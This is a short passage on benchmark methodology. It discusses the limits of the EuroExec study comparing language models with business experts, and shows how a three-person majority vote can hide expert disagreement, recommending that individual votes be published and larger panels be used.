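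*EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different scores. Adding newer models would also mean repeating the whole study, because the original experts are no longer available.

A majority vote can hide how unstable a panel's answer is. If 60% of a profession favours one answer and 40% another, two randomly chosen panels of three will reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. With a 90–10 split, the figure falls to about 5%. Publishing only the majority answer makes both questions look equally settled. Publishing the individual votes, and using more than three experts where they disagree, would let a checker give less weight to questions that divide the profession.
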